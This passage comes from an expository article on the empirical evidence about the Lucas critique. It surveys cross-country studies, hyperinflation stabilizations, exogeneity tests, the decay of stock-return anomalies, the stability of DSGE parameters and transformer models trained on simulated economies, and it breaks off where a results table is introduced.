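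This means ordinary statistics can inform more policy decisions than many economists believed after 1976. According to *Monetary Policy Models*, many or most of them took the critique to mean that month-to-month policy decisions were trivial or irrelevant, and that economists should study only the choice between rules. But a central bank deciding whether to raise interest rates by a quarter of a point, as it has dozens of times before, is choosing a new value under an existing rule. *Practical Policy Evaluation* models this decision as a game between a policymaker and a forward-looking public, and finds that under fairly weak conditions the policymaker can identify the best decision by running regressions on past data. The same regressions would not help a central bank that wanted to hold inflation at 10 percent permanently.

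## How large the effect is in economies and markets

The examples so far show that a fitted relation can shift when policy changes, but most of their numbers are invented. To measure a real shift, an economist has to observe the same relation under at least two regimes. Good opportunities to do this are rare because governments seldom change their rules, and usually change other things when they do.

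### Output and inflation in eighteen countries

One way around this is to compare countries. In Lucas's model of suppliers who cannot tell a local price rise from general inflation, erratic policy makes output respond less to a surprise. Lucas, in *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* (1973), tested this on annual data from 18 countries for 1951 to 1967. For each country he estimated

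$$g_t = -s\,\bar{n} + s\,n_t + b\,g_{t-1}$$

where $g_t$ is the gap between output and its trend, $n_t$ is the growth of total spending in money terms, $\bar{n}$ is the average of that growth, and $b$ measures how much of last year's gap persists. The slope $s$ is the part of a surprise rise in spending that becomes extra output in the same year. The rest becomes inflation. Eight of the countries looked like this (the standard deviations are square roots of the variances that Lucas published):

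| Country | Average inflation (%) | Standard deviation of spending growth (%) | Slope $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.91 |
| West Germany | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.82 |
| Canada | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| United Kingdom | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| Austria | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.32 |
| Sweden | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.29 |
| Paraguay | 15.7 | 18.6 | 0.02 |
| Argentina | 22.0 | 12.5 | 0.01 |

An extra 1 percent of spending raised output by 0.91 percent in the United States and by 0.01 percent in Argentina. The Argentine estimate has a standard error of 0.07, so the true figure could be as high as 0.15, still a small fraction of the American one. Going by the point estimates, a forecaster who applied the American figure to Argentina would have overestimated the effect of a stimulus by a factor of about 80.

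Lucas conceded that his sample of 18 countries contained in effect only two points, since spending was volatile in Argentina and Paraguay and fairly smooth everywhere else. Among the other sixteen countries, the correlation between the slope and the variance of spending growth is only about −0.2. Britain, for example, had the steadiest spending but a middling slope. The study therefore shows that the slope falls sharply under extreme policies, but it is little help in predicting what happens when a country like Canada becomes a bit more like Austria.

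The comparison between countries also doesn't establish that confused suppliers cause the difference in slope. With inflation at 20 percent a year, firms have to revise their price lists often, so extra spending passes into prices quickly even if nobody mistakes general inflation for a rise in local demand. Either explanation supports the critique, because both make the slope depend on policy. But the comparison cannot show that Argentina's slope would have risen if Argentine policy had become more stable.

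### The ends of four hyperinflations

Thomas Sargent's 1982 essay *The Ends of Four Big Inflations* examines Austria, Hungary, Poland and Germany, which abruptly changed their policy rules in the early 1920s. Their governments had been printing money to cover their deficits. Each government then set up a central bank that could refuse to lend to it and brought its budget close to balance. In all four countries, prices stopped rising almost immediately.

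Austrian prices rose by nearly half every month, on average, in the year before they leveled off in September 1922. Yet the number of banknotes in circulation grew about sixfold between August 1922 and the end of 1924. Under the old relation between money and prices, this growth would have caused another burst of inflation. It did not, because people now expected the crown to keep its value and were willing to hold far more crowns than before.

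Sargent had the American inflation of his own time in mind. In 1978 Arthur Okun had surveyed six Phillips-curve models, which implied on average that lowering inflation by one point would mean losing about 10 percent of a year's output. Sargent argued that the loss would be much smaller if the government changed its rule and people believed it. But the historian Elmus Wicker later found that unemployment rose substantially in Austria, Hungary and Poland after their stabilizations. A hyperinflation is also an unusually favorable case for Sargent's argument. Hardly anyone signs a long contract in a collapsing currency, so few old wage agreements need to be unwound, and the change in policy is hard to miss.

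The United States provided a harder test when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised interest rates steeply after 1979. Consumer price inflation fell from 13.5 percent in 1980 to 3.6 percent in 1985. If the normal unemployment rate was 6 percent, the excess unemployment from 1980 through 1985 adds up to the equivalent of 12.7 percentage points for one year. By the common rule of thumb that each point of unemployment lowers output by 2 percent, each point of lower inflation came with a loss of roughly 2.6 percent of a year's output. That is about a quarter of Okun's figure, although falling oil prices also helped reduce inflation. The country still went through a deep recession, which it would have largely avoided if the public had fully believed Volcker in 1979.

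### What caused the inflation of the 1970s

The economists whose models Lucas had attacked mostly accepted his logic but denied that it explained the 1970s. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) collects their replies. Alan Blinder thought that inflation had risen mainly because of bad luck with oil and food prices. Lucas's readers assumed that the government had deliberately chosen more inflation, and that this had changed the correlation between inflation and unemployment. Once economists added oil prices to the Phillips curve, it fitted the data again.

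Lawrence Klein made a similar point with the Wharton model. In his simulations, an ordinary change in taxes or spending produced the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but a rise in food or fuel prices increased both. Otto Eckstein used another large model, DRI, to estimate how much each of six shocks contributed to the stagflation. Energy contributed the most, followed by food. Monetary policy, the devaluation of the dollar and price controls came next, and the fiscal policy of 1969 to 1974 contributed the least. Eckstein concluded that changes of policy regime had been a minor source of forecasting errors.

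These results show that the old models could reproduce stagflation without any change in their parameters. They don't show that the parameters stayed the same, because a model with enough outside shocks can fit a decade of stagflation in several ways. Oil alone also doesn't easily explain the timing. In 1971, two years before the first oil shock, unemployment was 5.9 percent and inflation was 4.4 percent, whereas Samuelson and Solow's menu had paired about that rate of unemployment with stable prices.

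Blinder's more direct argument was that if people had come to expect persistent inflation, the coefficients on past inflation in the Phillips curve should have changed. He found no evidence that they had. Goutsmedt and colleagues add that Olivier Blanchard ran a similar test in 1984, after Volcker's change of policy, and also found support for the traditional curve. In *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues call these replies pragmatic, which seems fair. Blinder and Stanley Fischer accepted that the critique could be correct, but complained that its supporters had never measured it.

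*The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, a 2022 study by Jonathon Hazell, Juan Herreño, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson, separated the slope from expectations by comparing American states in the same period. All states share one central bank, so a change in expected long-run inflation should affect prices in every state alike. The comparison therefore removes most of the effect of those expectations and leaves the effect of local unemployment. The study used new state-level price indexes going back to 1978 and concentrated on goods and services that people buy locally.

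Hazell and colleagues found that the slope of the Phillips curve was already small in the early 1980s and has declined only modestly since. Unemployment therefore cannot account for most of the fall in inflation under Volcker, which they attribute mostly to changed beliefs about long-run monetary policy. This is good evidence for Lucas's mechanism, but it was the level of the curve that shifted, and its slope hardly changed. This may also explain why Blanchard's equation kept working. The equation used past inflation as a proxy for expected inflation, and the proxy fell as actual inflation fell.

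Average American inflation fell from 8.0 percent in 2022 to 2.9 percent in 2024, while unemployment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 percent. Firmly held expectations of low inflation would explain why unemployment rose so little, but so would the repair of supply chains after the pandemic. Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson argued in 2023 that the Phillips curve is steep when vacant jobs outnumber the unemployed and flat otherwise. If they are right, the estimated slope can differ between two periods even though neither the policy rule nor anyone's view of it has changed.

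### Testing whether a relation survives

Economists have also developed formal tests for the critique. The central idea is *super exogeneity*, a term that Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced in 1983. *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon, 1998) discusses it alongside two related properties, weak and strong exogeneity. Suppose a statistician wants to explain planting by the subsidy. If the subsidy is *weakly* exogenous, the statistician can estimate the planting equation without also modelling how the legislature sets subsidies. If it is *strongly* exogenous, past planting doesn't affect subsidies either, and the statistician can forecast the subsidy first and then use it to forecast planting. If it is *super* exogenous, the coefficients of the planting equation stay the same when the legislature changes its rule,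 so the statistician can use the equation to predict the effects of a new rule.

To test for this, the statistician first models $x$ on its own and looks for dates when its behavior changed. The test requires at least one such change. The statistician then lets the coefficients of the planting equation differ before and after those dates. In the earlier farm example, the response to a dollar of subsidy should fall from 1.8 to 0.6 thousand acres among farmers who plan ahead, and stay at 1.8 among those who are short of cash.

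Carlo Favero and David Hendry reviewed tests of this kind in 1992 and found little support for the critique. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Ericsson and Irons checked every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper for evidence on the critique. They found "virtually no evidence" that confirmed it, and numerous studies that refuted it for particular relations. Their own example was the demand for money in Britain, which passed the super exogeneity test.

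A relation that passes such a test deserves some trust, but money demand is an easy case. How much cash a household keeps depends mainly on its current spending and the interest it currently gives up, both of which it can observe. Unlike a firm buying machinery, it has little need to forecast policy years ahead. The British result therefore shows that the critique does not apply to every equation in a large model, but it is weak evidence about investment.

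Later tests concentrated on whole models of monetary policy. *Are 'Deep' Parameters Stable?* tests whether models in which people optimize hold up better across changes of monetary policy than models in which they do not. In theory they should, because they include expectations that the other models leave out. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer reported in 2003 that some forward-looking models were less stable than backward-looking ones, which predict inflation and output from their own past values. The backward-looking models also fitted the data better. Adding expectations to a model is therefore not enough to keep it stable when policy changes. The forward-looking models may have failed because they described people's expectations badly, so the result doesn't prove that people ignore policy.

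#### How much a failed test can tell

A test that finds no shift is informative only if it would probably have found one if there had been one. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, checked whether the super exogeneity test meets this condition. He simulated an economy in which people optimize and confirmed that policy changes had quantitatively important effects on their behavior. When he applied the test to data from this economy, it could not detect the shift in samples of the size that economists usually have.

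A large change in behavior can be hard to detect statistically. In the example of the farmers who plan ahead, the response to a dollar of subsidy falls by two-thirds when the rule changes. Suppose the statistician has 15 years of data under each rule, subsidies vary with a standard deviation of 5 dollars, and weather and other accidents move planting with a standard deviation of 10,000 acres. A conventional test at the 5 percent level would then detect the change less than 40 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 44 years of data under each rule. The change is hard to detect partly because average planting stays the same. If the average had shifted, predictions from the old relation would be wrong in the same direction every year, which is much easier to notice than a change in slope around the same average.

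Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, built a small model of the American economy and changed only the central bank's rule for setting interest rates, roughly as the Federal Reserve had changed it around 1980. Under the old rule, the bank raised interest rates by only 0.4 points for each extra point of inflation. If people expect inflation under such a rule, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, spending rises, and the inflation they expected can come about. The new rule responds more strongly to inflation, which removes this possibility, and inflation and output then become less volatile and depend less on their own past values.

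Standard stability tests assume that the random errors in an equation are equally large before and after a policy change. In Lubik and Surico's model, the new policy makes the errors smaller. The tests can then give too much weight to the noise of the first period and miss a real change in the coefficients. When Lubik and Surico allowed for the difference in error size, the tests detected the shift in the artificial data and also detected one in actual American data.

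The American result is stronger evidence than the result from the artificial economy, which was built to obey the critique. But it shows only that the coefficients changed at about the same time as policy. Energy prices and bank regulation also changed around 1980, and a stability test cannot identify which of these changes was responsible. Lindé's and Lubik and Surico's findings still make the older negative results much less convincing. If a test usually misses a shift, even a hundred papers reporting no shift are weak evidence, especially since many of them studied the same few episodes.

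### Why ordinary policy may not cause much trouble

Estimates of the Federal Reserve's policy rule suggested that it had changed considerably over several decades, yet equations that predict the economy from its own past looked stable. In 2005 Glenn Rudebusch offered another explanation for this, one that does not assume the tests were at fault. When he changed the policy rule in forward-looking models by as much as the Federal Reserve's had changed, the equations fitted to the resulting data changed only a little. On this account Lucas was right about the mechanism, but the changes in American policy were too small, and the equations too insensitive, for it to matter much.

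Rudebusch disagrees with Lubik and Surico about how to represent the 1970s. In Lubik and Surico's model, the old rule was weak enough to allow self-fulfilling inflation, so replacing it changed the nature of the economy and not just the size of a few responses. They point out that earlier studies, including Rudebusch's, had not considered this kind of change. Whether the shift was large therefore depends partly on whether American inflation in the 1970s was self-fulfilling, which economists can judge only through a model.

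In *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models* (1982), Christopher Sims argued that permanent changes of policy rule are rare, and that economists had been wrong to treat them as the typical policy decision. Most of the time, officials are deciding what to do this month under arrangements that the public knows well. Although they choose deliberately, the public sees their decision as one more draw from a familiar distribution. If people already expect interest rates to rise and fall as they have in the past, another such move gives them no reason to change how they form their forecasts. An equation fitted to the earlier moves should then predict the effects of this one.

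Like Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon, Sims thought that people already expect that policy rules may change. The less a new government's program surprises them, the smaller the errors of an existing statistical model should be.

Leeper and Zha call a policy intervention *modest* if it does not significantly change people's beliefs about how policy is set, and they show how economists can calculate whether an intervention qualifies. Using an estimated model of American monetary policy, they found that many of the interventions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest but can still have sizable effects on output and inflation.

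The argument is limited because policymakers have to know which interventions are modest before making them. Leeper and Zha judge whether an intervention is modest by comparing it with what the current regime normally produces. This works when the public has seen only ordinary policy for a long time, but less well after a financial crisis or a change of government, when people are already looking for signs of a new rule.

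### Stock prices after an academic discovery

Financial markets allow a more precise measurement, because economists know roughly when traders learned something new. Since the 1970s, academics have published hundreds of *predictors*, characteristics of a company that seem to forecast the return on its shares. For example, shares that have done well over the past year have tended to keep doing well for some months. Investors who read about such a pattern can buy the shares expected to do well and bet against the others, which pushes prices toward the point where the pattern disappears.

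McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), examined 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies. For each predictor, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the lowest. They compared the portfolio's returns in three periods: the years the original study used, the time between the end of that data and publication, which averaged 56 months, and the time after publication.

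The three periods help separate three explanations. If a pattern was a fluke researchers found by searching through enough data, it should vanish as soon as the sample ends, even before publication. If it was a fair reward for taking risk, it should survive publication, because investors who learn about it have no reason to trade differently. If it was a pricing mistake, it should shrink once traders know about it.

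The portfolios McLean and Pontiff studied earned an average of 0.58 percent a month in the original samples. Compared with that average, returns were 26 percent lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 percent as the most that statistical bias could explain, because some traders will have seen a working paper before publication and their trading could account for part of the fall. This leaves at least 32 percentage points for traders' response to publication.

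The timing broadly supports them. Returns did not fall in the first year after the samples ended, then ran about 0.2 points a month lower until two years after publication. They were more than 0.4 points below the original average in the third and fourth years, and about 0.34 points below it after the fifth. Trading in the affected shares also increased after publication, and short sellers bet more heavily against the shares expected to do badly based on each predictor. Returns stayed higher for predictors that relied on shares that were risky or expensive to trade. A general decline in returns does not explain the result, since comparing predictors in the same month still gives a fall of 53 percent after publication.

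Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, cast doubt on how much of this decline in returns was caused by publication. They had a computer form 29,000 ratios from companies' accounts and kept the ones that had predicted returns in the same periods as the published studies. Most of these ratios had never been published as predictors, yet they retained 51 percent of their original returns after those periods, compared with 53 percent for published predictors.

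This makes it hard to attribute the 32 percent to academic papers in particular, but it does not rule out adaptation, because traders can search company accounts too. Many of the computer's best ratios also measured the same things as published predictors, such as investment and the issue of new shares, so trading on one could have weakened the other. Among the strongest themes that the computer found in data for 1963 to 1980, average returns did not decline from 1981 to 2004, then fell to about 40 percent of their original level. That pattern suggests that a market-wide change in the 2000s, such as cheap electronic trading, played a part as well as publication. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting (2025)* makes the general point that a falling return does not by itself show that investors have crowded into a strategy. Chance can produce the same decline, as can changes in risk,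 trading costs or the set of companies.

Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, examined 241 patterns in stock returns across 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. If the original findings had been mostly flukes, they should have failed everywhere. Investors in other countries can read the same journals, so lack of knowledge does not explain the difference either. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading keep investors from exploiting what they know.

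The size of companies points the same way. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, calculated the median monthly return of about 200 published strategies, in hundredths of a percentage point:

| Shares included | Through 2005 | After 2005 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 48 | 19 | 60% |
| Without the smallest companies | 26 | 7 | 73% |

The decline is larger among bigger companies, whose shares are cheaper to trade. Their remaining return is about 1 percent a year before trading costs, which would probably cancel it out. Chen and Welch also find that the differences among the surviving strategies are about as large as luck would produce. An investor who chose a strategy by its average return before 2006 would have relied on a figure that was accurate for that period but of little use afterward.

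### When to expect a large shift

The size of the error depends on how far the rule moves. If the lasting part of the farm subsidy drops from 90 to 80 percent, the response to a dollar falls from 1.8 to 1.6 thousand acres, and the old equation's prediction is 12.5 percent too high, which most planners could tolerate. If the lasting part drops to 30 percent, the old equation predicts three times the true response. Many of the American policy changes that economists have tested look more like the first case, while the stabilizations of the 1920s look like the second.

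For the effect to be large, the decision behind the relation also has to depend on forecasts. A firm deciding whether to buy a machine this year or next cares a lot about next year's tax credit, which is why the credit's effect in Lucas's calculations varied sevenfold with the policy rule. British households deciding how much cash to hold cared mostly about current conditions. An economist can often distinguish these cases before running a regression by asking what the people deciding would want to know about the future.

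People must then learn about the change and be able to act on it. The Austrian government announced its reform to everyone at once, whereas people may take years to recognize an unexplained drift in monetary policy. American traders could act on a published pattern within minutes and at little cost, and the pattern faded. Where trading was harder, similar patterns survived even though anyone could read about them.

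The gain from responding also has to be worth the trouble. If inflation is 2 percent, a wage fixed for a year loses about 2 percent of its buying power by the end of that year, and the worker may reasonably ignore the loss. At Argentina's average of 22 percent, the loss is 18 percent, and almost anyone would start following the price statistics.

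## Modelling the decision-makers instead of the correlation

Economists responded to Lucas mainly by estimating what drives people's decisions, then working out what people would decide under the new policy. In the farm example, farmers plant 1.8 thousand more acres for each extra dollar of subsidy when 90 percent of any rise lasts into the next year. If they plant according to the subsidy they expect, they must plant 1.8 divided by 0.9, or 2 thousand, more acres for each extra dollar they expect. Under a new rule that lets only 30 percent of a rise last, the statistician can predict that they will plant 2 times 0.3, or 0.6 thousand, more acres for each extra dollar of subsidy. This prediction is correct, and apart from the new rule's 30 percent, it uses only numbers from the old regime.

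The assumption that farmers look ahead did not come from the data. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the cash-strapped farmers in the neighboring country, but they would go on planting 1.8.

Models that apply this method to a whole economy are called *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models. They are dynamic because people in them plan for the future, and stochastic because random shocks hit the economy. General equilibrium means the model determines prices and quantities in all its markets together. *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (2022) repeats the usual account of their origin, which starts with a 1982 model by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Later versions changed many economic assumptions but mostly kept the *representative agent*, a single imaginary household that stands for all households. They also kept the claim that tastes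 and technology stay the same when policy changes.

### Solving a small model under two rules

A minimal DSGE model of monetary policy has three equations, with every variable measured as a deviation from its normal level:

$$g_t = E_t g_{t+1} - \omega\,(i_t - E_t\pi_{t+1})$$

$$\pi_t = \beta E_t\pi_{t+1} + \kappa g_t + u_t$$

$$i_t = \lambda\pi_t$$

The first equation describes households choosing between spending now and later. The output gap $g_t$ falls when the interest rate $i_t$ exceeds expected inflation, because saving then pays better. The parameter $\omega$ measures how readily households postpone spending. The second equation describes firms, which care about future inflation because the prices they set may have to last for several quarters. The shock $u_t$ is a rise in costs, such as more expensive oil, and a fraction $\rho$ of it remains in the next quarter. The third equation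 is the central bank's rule.

The parameter $\kappa$ measures how much strong demand raises prices. Most models derive it from Guillermo Calvo's 1983 assumption that a randomly chosen share of firms can change their prices each quarter. If the share of firms stuck with old prices falls from 75 to 60 percent, the standard formula makes $\kappa$ about three times as large.

To solve the model, guess that people expect inflation and the output gap to fade at the same rate as the shock, so that $E_t\pi_{t+1} = \rho\pi_t$ and $E_t g_{t+1} = \rho g_t$. Substituting this into the equations gives

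$$g_t = -\frac{\omega(\lambda-\rho)}{1-\rho}\,\pi_t, \qquad \pi_t = \frac{u_t}{1-\beta\rho+\kappa\omega(\lambda-\rho)/(1-\rho)}$$

Both variables are multiples of $u_t$, so they do fade at the rate people expected, and the guess was correct. (It is the only stable solution as long as $\lambda$ is above 1. Below that, inflation can become self-fulfilling, as under Lubik and Surico's weak rule.)

Suppose $\omega = 1$, $\beta = 0.99$, $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, and a shock directly adds one point to inflation. If the bank raises interest rates by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, inflation rises by 1.4 points in total and output falls by 2.8 percent. If it raises them by 3 points, inflation rises by 1.0 point and output falls by 5.0 percent. A statistician with data from the first rule would find that output falls by 2 percent for each point of inflation. Under the second rule it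 falls by 5 percent, and someone who knew $\omega$ could have calculated this before the bank changed its rule.

An economist can infer $\omega$ from the first regime, just as they could infer the farmers' willingness to plant. They can estimate $\rho$ from how quickly inflation fades and $\lambda$ from interest rates. Given both, a slope of −2 implies an $\omega$ of 1. Estimating $\kappa$ requires other evidence, such as shocks to demand or records of how often firms change their prices.

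### When deep parameters move

Lucas argued that the old models were not structural, and Cogley (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, explains why DSGE models might not be either. Economists estimate a model by choosing the parameter values that best fit the data. With enough data, these values approach the true ones in any regime if the model is correct. If the model is wrong somewhere, they approach whatever values best make up for the mistake. A new policy changes the data, so the best-fitting values usually change too, including those that are supposed to describe tastes and technology.

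Suppose, for example, that the statistician wrongly treats the cash-strapped farmers as forward-looking. Their estimated willingness to plant for an expected dollar is 2 under the old rule but 1.8 divided by 0.3, or 6, under the new one, so a supposedly deep parameter triples even though no farmer does anything differently.

#### Evidence from American data

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez looked for such movement in 2007. They estimated a DSGE model of the United States in which a parameter could drift over time and people knew that it might. The parameters for how often firms change prices and wages drifted with inflation, and firms seemed to change their prices more often when inflation was high. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez concluded that Calvo's device is not structural over the range of policies that the United States has experienced.

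Cogley doubts this conclusion because they let only one parameter drift at a time. Suppose that the Federal Reserve's new policy after 1979 made inflation fade faster. A model that holds the policy rule fixed cannot attribute this to policy. If it lets only the parameter for how far firms automatically raise prices in line with past inflation drift, that parameter will change instead. Cogley and Argia Sbordone had first allowed trend inflation to drift, then found a single set of pricing parameters that fitted five different years between 1961 and the early 2000s. Those parameters implied that half of all prices change within about 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months in records of individual prices. The model's inflation forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with those of an unrestricted statistical model.

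So the pricing parameters may have been stable enough for American policy, but they could hardly stay the same at every rate of inflation. A firm that changes its prices every four months when inflation is 3 percent would lose a lot of money if it kept to that schedule when inflation was 50 percent.

Hurtado, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, tested the consequences for policy more directly, by examining what officials in the early 1970s would have concluded from a modern model. The model, published by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters in 2007, resembles those that many central banks use. Hurtado estimated it on data for 1948 to 1967, then added one year at a time and recalculated the effect of an interest rate cut. With data up to 1967, the cut raised output twice as much as inflation in the first year, but with data up to 1973 it raised them equally. The slope of an old-fashioned Phillips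 curve fell in much the same way over those years.

Nearly all of the change in the DSGE model came from four parameters. One was the average length of wage agreements, which fell from about 6 quarters to 4. The other three described households' tastes, including how much more people work when wages rise, which should not depend on monetary policy. Hurtado cannot show that policy caused the shift, and does not test whether it is larger than chance would produce. Yet officials who relied on the model would have seen their trade-off worsen soon after they tried to exploit it, as the users of Phillips curves did. One advantage of the model was that it ruled out any permanent trade-off from the start.

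#### Evidence from artificial economies

Nobody knows the true parameters behind real data, so several economists have built artificial economies, changed the policy in them, and fitted simpler models to the results.

Cogley and Yagihashi (2011), in *Are DSGE Approximating Models Invariant to Shifts in Policy?*, tested whether the parameters of a central bank's model stay the same when policy changes. Firms in their artificial economy change a price when the benefit exceeds the cost, but the central bank's model follows Calvo in assuming that firms get to change prices at random times. After a policy shift like the one under Volcker, the estimated parameters moved, some of them considerably, but the model remained a useful guide to policy. Yagihashi (2011), in *Are DSGE Approximating Models Invariant to Shifts in Policy?: A Credit Channel Experiment*, left the credit market out of the central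 bank's model and found even larger shifts, which again did little extra harm to welfare. A central bank can choose well with a faulty model if the model ranks the policies correctly, even if it gets their effects wrong.

Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010), in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, found a more serious problem with fiscal policy. Households in their artificial economy have the same tastes but differ in productivity and savings. They can borrow only a limited amount, and each works either full time or not at all. Chang and colleagues matched the spread of wealth and earnings to that of the United States, then fitted a standard model with one representative household to the artificial economy's total output, consumption and employment.

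On 50 years of quarterly data, a standard statistical comparison favored the representative-household model over a flexible model without economic theory by odds of about ten billion to one. But part of this good fit was spurious. In the estimated model, random shocks to the household's tastes accounted for more than a third of the variation in hours worked, although nobody's tastes in the artificial economy ever changed.

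One of the estimated parameters was the labor supply elasticity, the percentage by which work increases when wages rise by 1 percent. Chang and colleagues had set each household's willingness to shift work between periods at 0.4, but the estimate for the representative household was around 2. This number depends on how many people are close to taking or leaving a job, and policy affects that. When the government cut the tax on labor income, employment rose from 60 to 64 percent. Most people who had been close to taking a job now had one, so a further rise in wages would attract fewer people, and the estimated elasticity fell. Estimated productivity fell too, because the new workers were less productive than the existing ones. More generous transfers had the opposite effects. A higher tax on capital hardly changed employment, and the parameters stayed about the same.

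An economist who used the old estimates to predict the effects of the new policies would have made errors much larger than the model's margin of error. That margin covers uncertainty about the parameters under the old regime, but not the possibility that they change under the new one. Collecting more data before the reform would shrink the margin without reducing the error. *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Policy-(In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters*, a later version of the paper, accepts that economists cannot always model every kind of household, but warns that the parameters of a highly aggregated model may change when policy does.

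The remedy therefore works for responses the model represents correctly, such as saving under a higher capital tax in this example, but fails when the policy acts through something the modeler has averaged away.

### Policy is also a choice

Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon's objection applies even if the model is correct. An economist who recalculates decisions under a new $\lambda$ assumes that $\lambda$ can be changed at will while everything else stays the same. But governments change their rules for reasons. If people's decision rules depend on their circumstances, so do the government's, and $\lambda$ is no more a fixed parameter than the coefficients that Lucas criticized.

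Suppose harvests become more erratic, and the legislature responds by making subsidies shorter-lived. Erratic harvests may also make farmers more cautious, so that they plant fewer acres for each dollar they expect. The calculated response of 0.6 thousand acres would then be correct for a change in the rule alone, but it would be a poor forecast, because the erratic harvests that led to the new rule also changed the farmers' behavior.

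Grossman proposed modelling policymakers' choices too. The forecaster would then work out how both the legislature and the farmers would respond if harvests became more erratic. This should improve forecasts, but it leaves less room to ask what the legislature ought to do, because the model now determines the policy. Officials who are really undecided between two rules still need to calculate what would happen under each, so the objection seems more damaging to forecasts than to advice.

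### Predicting a new rule from measured shocks

Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf showed in 2023 that economists can sometimes predict the effects of a new policy rule without a full model. Their method assumes, as many DSGE models do, that the rule affects households and firms only through the interest rates they expect. If a series of policy surprises under the old rule leads people to expect the same interest rates as a new rule would, they should behave the same way in both cases.

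For a made-up example, suppose that an oil shock under the old rule raises inflation by 2 points this year and 1.6 points next year, and lowers this year's output by 1 percent. The central bank wants to know what would happen if it kept inflation on target in both years. From past surprises, economists have measured two effects:

| Policy surprise | Inflation this year | Inflation next year | Output this year |
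|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates now | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| News of higher interest rates next year | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.75 |

Adding 1.6 units of the first surprise and 0.8 units of the second to the oil shock cancels the inflation in both years. Output this year falls by 2.4 percent, the sum of 1 percent from the oil shock, 0.8 percent from the first surprise and 0.6 percent from the second. The calculation uses no estimate of anybody's tastes and, in Marschak's terms, relies only on the assumptions the question requires.

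In McKay and Wolf's method, both surprises have to come at the start, so that people learn the whole path of interest rates at once and plan accordingly. In an older method, economists imposed the new rule by adding a new surprise in every period. People in that calculation keep expecting the old rule and are wrong every time, which is the error Lucas described.

The most important assumption is that the rule affects people only through the policy path they expect. Lucas's own model of suppliers violates it, because a rule that makes inflation steadier changes how suppliers interpret every price they see. The assumption fails in a similar way for households that cannot tell what the central bank is doing. Adding together past policy surprises will not reveal this effect, because they all occurred under the old rule.

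The effects also have to be proportional and add up, so that a surprise 1.6 times as large has 1.6 times the effect. This is reasonable for small changes, but not when interest rates have reached zero and cannot fall much further. Finally, an exact answer requires a measured surprise for every future date at which the new rule would alter interest rates, and economists have only a few. McKay and Wolf used two published series of American monetary surprises, which moved interest rates for different lengths of time, and looked for the combination closest to the new rule. The approximation is good if the new rule requires interest rate paths like those that the surprises produced, but nobody has measured surprises that would add up to a lasting inflation rate of 10 percent.

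### Neural networks trained on simulated economies

Lucas criticized equations with a few fixed coefficients. A neural network can represent far more complicated relations, so some economists have asked whether one could learn from data the function $\theta(\lambda)$, which describes how behavior changes with the rule.

In *Can a Transformer "Learn" Economic Relationships?*, Gupta and Imas trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on data simulated from a New Keynesian model similar to the three equations above, using many parameter values. They then tested it on parameter values not used in training. Over 50 periods, its predictions of output, inflation and interest rates nearly matched the true values, missing slightly at the extreme peaks and troughs. It was less accurate at predicting the effects of a single shock, such as an unexpected change in policy. The first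 response usually had the right sign and roughly the right size, but the predicted path then swung too much and sometimes changed sign.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the transformer received both the parameters of the economy and the shocks as inputs. A commentary on the whymacro Substack, *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, points out that a DSGE model is a function of those two inputs, and that no real forecaster observes either. The test values also came from the same range as the training values. When the economist Apoorva Lal tried values further outside that range, the predictions got worse.

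Gupta and Imas acknowledged the problem with the inputs and ran a second experiment, in which the transformer received only the history of the economic variables. The transformer made smaller errors than a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking unobserved quantities. They conclude that the critique still applies to transformers but is less damaging to them than to the models of the 1970s, at least for nearby policies.

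The commentary takes its title from a paper by Siddhartha Chib and Fei Tan, *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025), whose transformer did have the inputs of a real forecaster. Chib and Tan trained it on a mixture of actual American data and data simulated from the Smets-Wouters model, with the simulated data making up 90 percent of the total. Its forecasts reflected the tendency of near-zero interest rates to persist, but failed to predict when rates would rise. It also predicted deflation with high confidence just before the inflation surge of 2021. These tests measure forecasting, so even better results would not show how the transformer performs under a new rule.

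Xu (2026) tested this in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*. A *world model* is a network that learns to predict what its environment will do next, so that a planner can try out actions in advance. Xu trained several networks on data from simulated economies under a single policy rule, then tested them under another. Xu also trained the same networks on an equal amount of data that covered many rules and larger shocks. The table shows their errors under the new rule in two economies, scaled by how much each variable moved in the original data. Under the original rule, the errors were between about 0.004 and 0.08.

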